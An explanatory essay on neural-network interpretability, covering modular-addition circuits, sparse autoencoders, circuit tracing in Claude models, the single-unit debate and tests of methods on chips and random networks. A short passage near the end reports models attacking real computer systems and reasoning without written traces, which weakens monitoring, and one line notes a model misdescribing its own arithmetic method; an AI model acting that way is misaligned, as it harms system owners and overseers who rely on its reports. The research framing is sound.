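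The network had one attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another, followed by one layer of 512 ordinary units. The numbers from 0 to 112 make 12,769 pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them. They entered each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90.

The trained network turns each number into an angle. In a simplified example with modulus 7, a full turn of 360° divides into seven steps of about 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. They add up to 411.4°, which is 51.4° past a full turn, the angle for 1. This is the right answer, since 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

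The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle. It combines two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

For 3 and 5, that is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every candidate answer c:

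score(c) = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The correct answer scores 1, because the difference is zero and the cosine of zero is 1. With modulus 113, a single angle per number would give the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. The network widens this margin by using several angles for each number and adding up the scores. The table shows this for 3 + 5 modulo 7, with a second set of angles that turns twice as far per number as the first.

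| Candidate | Score, single angles | Score, double angles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The real network used five sets of angles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic step of about 3.2°.

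Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that lead from the 512 units to the answers consist almost entirely of ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five sets. For 433 of the units, waves from a single set explain more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. When they replaced the activations of those 433 units with values from a formula, the network's error rose by 3 percent and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five sets from the output greatly increased the error, while keeping only the five sets reduced it by 70 percent.

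The explanation also accounts for a delayed jump in performance during training, which researchers call grokking. The network soon answered every pair in its training data correctly, but it failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly learned to answer those too. By tracking the five sets of angles, Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorized answers for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the angle procedure until about pass 9,400, with no visible improvement on new pairs. The jump came afterward, as the network lost the memorized answers. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the jump did not happen without it or a similar constraint.

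This is relevant to the comparison between networks and databases because the same network first held something like a table of answers and later a rule for addition. Its score on the training pairs was perfect in both periods. Researchers could tell which one it relied on by testing it on new pairs, and they could see the rule forming by examining the network's internals.

### Other procedures for the same sums

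Networks of similar design can learn different methods for modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes some that mostly average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles.

With modulus 7, the pairs 3 and 5, 0 and 1, and 2 and 6 all add up to 1. The midpoints between the points in each pair lie inside the circle, on one straight line through its center. Each of the seven possible answers has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza, and a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The lines meet at the center, so the answer is harder to read when the midpoint is close to the center. For 4 and 4 the midpoint is on the circle, but for 2 and 6, which are nearly opposite each other, it is only 0.22 of the way from the center to the circle. The networks often made up for this by running several imperfect copies of the procedure in parallel.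 When the researchers varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the trained networks switched sharply from one procedure to the other.

These networks differ in the same way as the two XOR networks, although here training produced the difference. An explanation of one network is a good hypothesis about the other, but someone has to check it.

The two procedures use different arithmetic, but according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Each remainder alone allows several evenly spaced candidates, but only 8 fits both. Similarly, each group of units in the networks favors a set of roughly evenly spaced answers,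 and together the groups single out one. Whether the procedures are the same therefore depends on the level of description, and people who ask whether a network and a brain work alike need to say which level they mean.

### Features in large language models

Nobody can work out the procedure of a large language model in this way. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for one layer and one task, and the task had a known mathematical structure. For a language model, researchers first have to find out what the activations represent.

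Researchers studying single units in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, found some with a clear meaning, but also one that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Single units in language models seemed even less promising. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire recalls two attempts from 2023 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In one, Anthropic scored the units of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median unit got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the other, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of units interpretable.

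The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units spreads each concept over several units. Suppose a layer has two activations but has to represent dogs, cars and trees. It could use the pairs (1, 0) for a dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a tree, which point in directions 120° apart. A later unit that detects dogs can multiply the two activations by 1 and 0, add the results and replace a negative sum with zero. It gets 1 for a dog and 0 for a car or a tree. If a dog and a car appear together, the pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the dog unit and a similar unit for cars each get about 0.5. These signals are weaker but still usable, so the scheme works well if the concepts seldom occur together. But a researcher who looks only at the first activation will see it change for all three concepts and may decide that it has no meaning.

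A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf

error = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f)

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the offsets b. The last term penalizes active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty, so training favors descriptions that use only a few features at a time. In the example with two activations, training would ideally produce one feature for dogs, one for cars and one for trees. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

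Many of the features matched recognizable concepts, but the rebuilt activations were often poor copies. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed, though he said the conversion into computing power was hard to get right. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using them to steer the models, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a post on the Stanford researcher Chris Potts's blog.

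### How researchers trace an answer

Features show what a model represents at some point in its work. To find out how it gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to follow the influence of features on each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a method for doing this at Anthropic:

1. They train a replacement for the model's ordinary units. Its features take in the activations at one layer and try to reproduce what the units contribute at that layer and later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features.
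2. They run the model on one prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement gets a contribution wrong. They also hold the attention pattern fixed, so that it stays settled which words pass information to which.
3. The input to each feature is now a plain sum. A feature with activation a that connects to another feature with weight w contributes a · w. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.6, the contribution is 1.2.
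4. They discard the parts that matter least for the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the parts and reduces the behavior explained by 20 percent.
5. They alter features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the trace.

One of their examples is the acronym of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt ended with an open bracket and the letter N, and the model added DAG. In the trace, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each fed into features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these fed into a feature for writing "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was partway through an acronym starting with N. "National" had hardly any influence in the trace. The researchers suspect that it mattered by directing the model's attention, which the method does not explain because step 2 holds attention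 fixed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a range of tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer as a single fact, so they replaced the Texas features with California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

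The model also plans ahead when it writes rhymes. After a line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. To add 36 and 59, it used one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit, which is addition modulo 10. (When asked, it described a different method.)

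These are real explanations, supported by interventions, but they cover a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues said the traces gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from the successes. The replacement features also reproduce the original model imperfectly. In an 18-layer test model, their most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts that were too easy. The correction in step 2 makes the outputs identical for the prompt under study, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same output doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. The results of their interventions mostly agreed with the traces. Even a pruned trace often had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

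Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says its developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The company later released tools that let outsiders trace open models. Its *open source circuit tracing* repeats the chief executive's view that understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities.

By the end of 2025, some of the field's leaders had lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to specific AI safety problems on which they could measure progress.

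### Whether single units were legible all along

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on single units. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Cammarata's first argument is that he and others misread the famous examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units for later units to recover. Cammarata, who found this example with Chris Olah in 2019, says that no later unit reads that combination of dog units.

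His second argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements developed to help deep layers learn. He then found 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions a single unit covered many kinds of car, and in the larger ones separate units covered specific kinds, whereas superposition suggests that a smaller network should mix more unrelated things together.

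For language models, he proposes that a unit starts with a narrow job and branches out from it during training. One unit detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think its jobs were unrelated. A unit's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

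*Media Monitor* (2026) summarized the objections that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

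Potts's description was fair for the part about language models, which rested on preliminary checks. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis. But more detailed evidence appeared in November.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of units, called experts. Cammarata is one of the co-authors. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each unit they examined, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

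- Another model used the description to judge whether the unit would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random passages.
- The researchers switched a unit off and fed in activations that a model had guessed from the description. In the range where the unit fires strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that any such repair could have fixed.
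- The agents wrote new texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The repair is the most convincing of these, because a vague description would have failed. Sorting passages in which a unit fires from random ones is easier. If a unit fires in one passage out of a thousand and the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will produce about 50 false alarms for every correct flag.

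In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit made the model more likely to write "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. The existing automated description of the unit did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, but that those units generally represented concepts related to the fact.

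Together, these results make it likely that the pessimism of 2023 about single units was exaggerated, but they reveal less about how easy it is to explain a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on 23 open models and measured how many units each needed per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families compared, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

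The transfer argument depends partly on whether networks get harder to explain as they grow. By this measure they do, because an explanation of one token has to cover more units, although the number of units grows more slowly than the network. The increase varies too much between families to predict how hard a brain would be to explain. The measure also leaves out how regular the units' work is. A hundred thousand units that follow one scheme, like the repeated columns of the fly's visual system, could be easier to explain than a thousand that share no scheme.

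Another objection is that a description may fit a unit's activity on ordinary text but fail in unusual situations, where safety researchers would most want to rely on it. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up reverse engineering largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior.

### What the percentages measure

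Cammarata's 90 percent, Hilton's 0.01 percent and the other figures people quote for how much is understood are percentages of different things, so they can differ widely without contradicting each other.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Selected prompts on which the replacement features gave the same next token as an 18-layer model |
| About 25% | Prompts for which researchers found the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku satisfying |
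| About 90% | Poles in Qwen3-32B that appeared to have one main job |
| 92.2% | Activations in the chosen experts that researchers could remove at the price of 2.9% more error |
| 95% | Passages that a model sorted correctly with the help of a unit's description |
| Less than 0.01% | The inner workings of top models |

The 92.2 percent figure shows that the model can mostly do without its weak activations, and so how much is left to explain. It does not measure understanding. It also depends on which units are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active units rather than 7.8 percent.

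The 90 percent figure depends on judgment, as Cammarata himself says. A unit that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so the figure changes with how weak an activation the researchers still count and whether they treat related things as one job. He considered leaving the figure out, but early readers felt lost without one.

Nobody has defined a unit of measurement for "inner workings", so Hilton's figure can only be a rough judgment. It makes more sense given what his organization wants from an explanation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of using a model's learned structure to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically, even if researchers have never seen it fail. Even a fully correct list of unit descriptions doesn't provide that estimate.

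Both figures could be right at once. Suppose a computation depends on 100 units, and each unit's description independently has a 90 percent chance of being correct. The chance that all 100 descriptions are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. Requiring all of them to be correct is stricter than necessary, because a mistake about a minor unit may not matter. But correct descriptions alone are not enough to explain the computation. Someone who knew what h₁ and h₂ stand for in XOR network A would still have to find out that the output unit subtracts one from the other.

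Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that most interpretability research studies what an AI is thinking, not the harder question of why it is thinking that. The descriptions of units mainly help answer the easier question, and the trace of the Dallas answer is a small success on the harder one.

Some researchers now put more effort into uses that don't require a complete answer to either. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but over the past year had shifted substantially toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much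 better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems, and people want to know why. Researchers can look for signs of such behavior in a model's activations before they can explain how the whole model works.

### Whether neuroscientists know more about brains

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that neuroscientists understand brains better than AI researchers understand language models. They attribute this partly to neuroscience being older and better funded, and take it as a sign that interpretability is hard. There is no common measure of understanding, so the fairest way to test the claim is to ask the same questions about brains and language models.

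| Question | Human brain | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does one cell or unit produce its output? | Well understood, though cells vary a lot | Known exactly |
| What rule changes the connections during learning? | Partly known | Known exactly, because people wrote it |
| What do the large parts do? | Known in outline, and similar from person to person | Known roughly, since most large parts have many roles |
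| What does a given cell or unit respond to? | Known for a small number of cells | Described for many units in some open models |
| By what steps does the system retrieve a fact? | Unknown at the level of cells | Traced for some prompts |
| By what steps does it interpret a sentence? | Unknown at the level of cells | Traced in fragments |

The claim is about human brains, which excludes much of the best evidence in neuroscience, such as the work on squid, flies and cats. Much of that work probably applies to people, but it doesn't explain language, the ability that people and language models most clearly share. Researchers know more about how models produce language than about how brains do. They have no human equivalent of the Dallas experiment, in which they found an intermediate step in a model, replaced it and got the answer they expected.

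Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger when it comes to the brain's large-scale organization. A neurologist can often tell from a patient's symptoms roughly where a stroke occurred, and a surgeon knows which areas to avoid to preserve speech. Interpretability researchers can seldom tell from a model's mistakes which part is at fault. The Transluce team identified the cause of a model's error in comparing 9.11 and 9.9, but only after inspecting the model's activations.

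The claim is true for anatomy and the effects of damage, but false for learning rules, individual elements and the steps that produce an answer. It was more plausible in early 2025, the period Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about, before most of the work on circuit tracing and interpretable units.

More recordings would bring neuroscientists closer to knowing how a person understands a sentence, but would do little for researchers who already have a model's weights and still need a short, reliable explanation of what they measure.

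Neuroscientists also have the advantage that the human brain evolves slowly, so what they learned about the visual cortex decades ago still applies to people born today. Anthropic published its traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. By the end of 2026, its researchers were examining Claude Mythos 5.2 and had to check again which of the old findings still held.

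## Testing the methods on systems whose answers are known

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers use much the same tools for recording and intervening. Nobody can look up the right answer for a brain or a large language model, so it is hard to tell how often these tools mislead. Some researchers have therefore tried them on systems that engineers understand completely, and on systems that contain nothing to find.

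### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the joke. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, but a biologist would get a hundred radios, cut a transistor out of each, and report that they now make a peculiar buzzing noise.

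*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did something like this to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the inside through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. The resulting simulation could run old video games, and Jonas and Kording chose three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors". They could record every transistor and wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

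They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small temporary stores). The circuit that adds them is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the standard methods of neuroscience led to this explanation.

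| Method | What it returned | What is true of the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort transistors into types by their wiring | Several types | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Remove transistors one at a time | Some that only one game needs | They do general jobs, such as adding |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" | The tuned ones examined don't directly set the brightness |
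| Correlate 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong order in the group, as in brains | The parts interact in very simple ways |
| Average the activity of a region | Rhythms that differ by region, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region from another's past | A map of influences | Some influences are real, others wrong or missing |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both exist, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

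To remove a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced it to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Removing a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In 200 cases it stopped two games, and in 186 it stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A transistor among those 186 could do the same job in every game, even though only Donkey Kong fails without it. Suppose it helps the adder carry a 1 into the next column. In decimal terms, a chip that can't carry still gets 12 + 5 right, but it gets 12 instead of 22 for 17 + 5. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame, it is the only one that fails. A fourth game that needed the carry would fail too, and so might Space Invaders if the test ran for a second longer. The experiment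 would correctly show that Donkey Kong depends on the transistor, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would wrongly imply that its function is specific to that game.

The chip results are good evidence that complete recordings don't explain a system by themselves. They are weaker evidence that neuroscience is on the wrong track, because Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while games were starting up. They acknowledge that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and neuroscientists do try to design tasks that isolate one ability. They also say that a better theory would have helped, since someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one. Theory helped in this way with the fly's compass, because researchers already had a theory of what to look for.

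### Whether a chip is a fair test

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that the same tools have worked better on brains than on the chip. Researchers have found neurons that respond to one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston, and they can erase chosen memories in animals. The essay attributes the difference to the way engineers design computers in separate layers. Chip designers hardly thought about games, game programmers could ignore the transistors, and either group could redesign its own layer as long as the connection between the layers stayed the same. This separation helps explain why a transistor's activity has little to do with what is on the screen.

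Development and learning change an animal's brain in small steps, and the animal has to keep functioning throughout. Nobody can redesign its vision from scratch and put it back in. Training a network is similar, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the final output. The essay suggests that this process ties the inner parts more closely to the things the system deals with, which would explain why researchers find so many readable units in networks and so few in a chip.

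This is a plausible guess, and its author calls it a guess. But joint adjustment doesn't guarantee parts that an experimenter will recognize. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, the units' activity follows waves, and a researcher would have learned as little from comparing it with the size of the answer as from comparing transistors with pixels. Researchers are also more likely to publish findings about units they can interpret. To find out whether the tools work better on networks, they have to test them on networks whose workings they already know.

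### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal tracked the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. If a scan divides a brain into 10,000 small volumes and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond.

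*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. A network with random weights is the equivalent of the dead fish. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from such networks with probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other common methods.

One of its experiments used BERT, an early language model. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, which looks like evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated:

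p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of the 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. No layer of the trained model passed this test.

Probes do well on random networks because random weights change the input but preserve much of its information. Suppose an input is 1 if a review contains "awful" and 0 if it doesn't, and a random weight multiplies it by −0.37. The activation is now −0.37 or 0, and a probe can learn that −0.37 means a bad review. The probe is using information that was already in the input, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

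Some findings remain after the comparison with random networks. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing. Another test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160m, a small language model, represented their names. The model's initial codes for the words gave an R² of about 0.45. After the codes passed through layers with random weights, the R² was about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the trained layers add geographic information, but the initial word codes already contained much of it.

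The same caution applies to the orbit networks. Probes scored about 0.9 even for the quantity a network represented less clearly, so the switch between force and shape is better evidence than any single score.

False discoveries of this kind should be easier to catch in networks than in brains, because interpretability researchers can make as many random networks as they like, while neuroscientists cannot grow a human brain with normal anatomy and random synapses.

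### One network with many explanations

A method can also produce several explanations of the same network that all pass its tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the task from the earlier example. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

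They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of one algorithm should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility but say it needs to be demonstrated. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last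 few layers alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how such rival explanations arise. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who deletes B finds that A is enough to produce the output, while one who deletes A finds the same of B. They can resolve the disagreement by setting X to 0 and forcing one of the units to 1.

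| | X = 1, no intervention | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if only A matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both units fits the results. The mouse experiments on planned movements were similar, since either half of the premotor cortex could hold the plan. In this example we know which intervention distinguishes between the explanations, but in a large network nobody knows that in advance.

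Circuit searches on language models are unstable too. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), one popular method returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. But different circuits can carry out the same procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They used groups of words ranging from common to rare, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models. The circuits for rare words were larger and seemed specialized. Yet connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups accounted for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

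Their search method removes connections one at a time. If a network has two routes that do the same job, small accidents determine which one the method keeps. Many of the competing circuits found in language models may therefore be partial descriptions of one redundant mechanism. This doesn't account for the XOR result, where two different algorithms passed the same test.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and answer from a memorized table when given the other. Silencing parts of the models directly had confirmed that six of them used different parts for the two rules, and the tests found the difference in those six. Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to make this kind of check.

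### Interventions that point to the wrong place

An intervention can change a network's behavior in the expected way and still mislead researchers about which part of the network normally produces that behavior. One common intervention is patching, in which researchers copy part of the activity from one run of a network into another.

Suppose an output unit should fire when a noun is plural. Three activations matter:

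- w is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and the output unit reads it.
- u has the same values as w, but nothing reads it.
- v is always 0 in ordinary use, although the output unit would respond to it.

The output unit fires if v + w > 0.4. A researcher suspects that u and v together represent plural, so she patches their average. In a run with a plural noun, u is 1 and v is 0, so the average is 0.5. She gives a run with a singular noun the same average by raising both to 0.5. Now v + w is 0.5 and the output unit fires. The patch works, but in ordinary use the signal passes only through w. The researcher has taken information from u, which has no effect on the output, and fed it into v, which is normally inactive.

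Makelov and colleagues found that patching can produce this illusion in real models, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recounts. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and steer a model. That defense is reasonable if the goal is only to steer, but someone trying to repair the plural rule would edit u or v and leave the fault in w.

Scores for whole circuits can also mislead. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network with zeros, averages or activity from another run. This also changes the conditions under which the circuit works, much as a drug in one region of a finch's brain disrupted song production in another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equally large circuits in which the better score went to the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well. In some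 cases, that circuit also scored higher than the reference circuit in a benchmark where researchers already knew the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that another shortcut, keeping every outgoing connection of a selected part instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind such claims. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway and that the chosen parts include every pathway that matters. Well-known papers have left these assumptions unstated.

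### Proofs about the worst case

Researchers with a reliable test for circuits still have to find a circuit to test. A network with 100 units contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten. If only one set works, and failed attempts don't show where to look next, the search may take trillions of interventions. The number of possible sets of any size grows exponentially with the number of units.

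Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that for many versions of the circuit discovery problem, no method that reads the weights is fast on every network unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. In one version, the task is to find a set of units, no larger than a given limit, that produces the network's output for one input when it runs alone. This problem is NP-hard, so a method that always solved it quickly would also give quick solutions to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The difficulty generally remains for shallow networks, and many versions are hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

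These proofs show that no fast method can succeed on all networks, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies routinely find good routes. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a sensible starting point when so little is known about the problem. They also think experiments suggest that real networks are at least as hard. That second point is doubtful, because a better method might succeed where existing ones have failed.

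They also prove that some more modest tasks are easy, such as finding a working circuit with at least one unit it can't do without, even if many of its other units are superfluous. A researcher can line up all the units and test only the first half. If that half works, she tries the first quarter, and if it doesn't, the first three quarters. She keeps halving the range until she finds a set that works but fails without its last unit. For a million units, this takes about 20 tests.

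The proofs give no special support to the transfer argument. They concern a kind of search that may be hard in some systems and easy in others, so they can't show that a brain is harder to explain than a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, lists incomplete explanations and poor scaling among the field's problems, but calls them open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

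For a specific claim about a specific network, researchers can sometimes calculate how much evidence they need. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give this lower limit for a test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually:

average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the acceptable risk of confirming a false claim. D is the average information one intervention provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. With α at 0.05 and D at 0.01, the limit is about 300 interventions.

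If the two mechanisms would produce identical data in the planned experiment, D is zero and no number of trials can distinguish them. He and colleagues built two networks, one with loops and one without, that give the same outputs at a chosen delay. As in the problem of the two sealed boxes, the networks cannot be distinguished from their inputs and outputs at that delay, but recording a single inner unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

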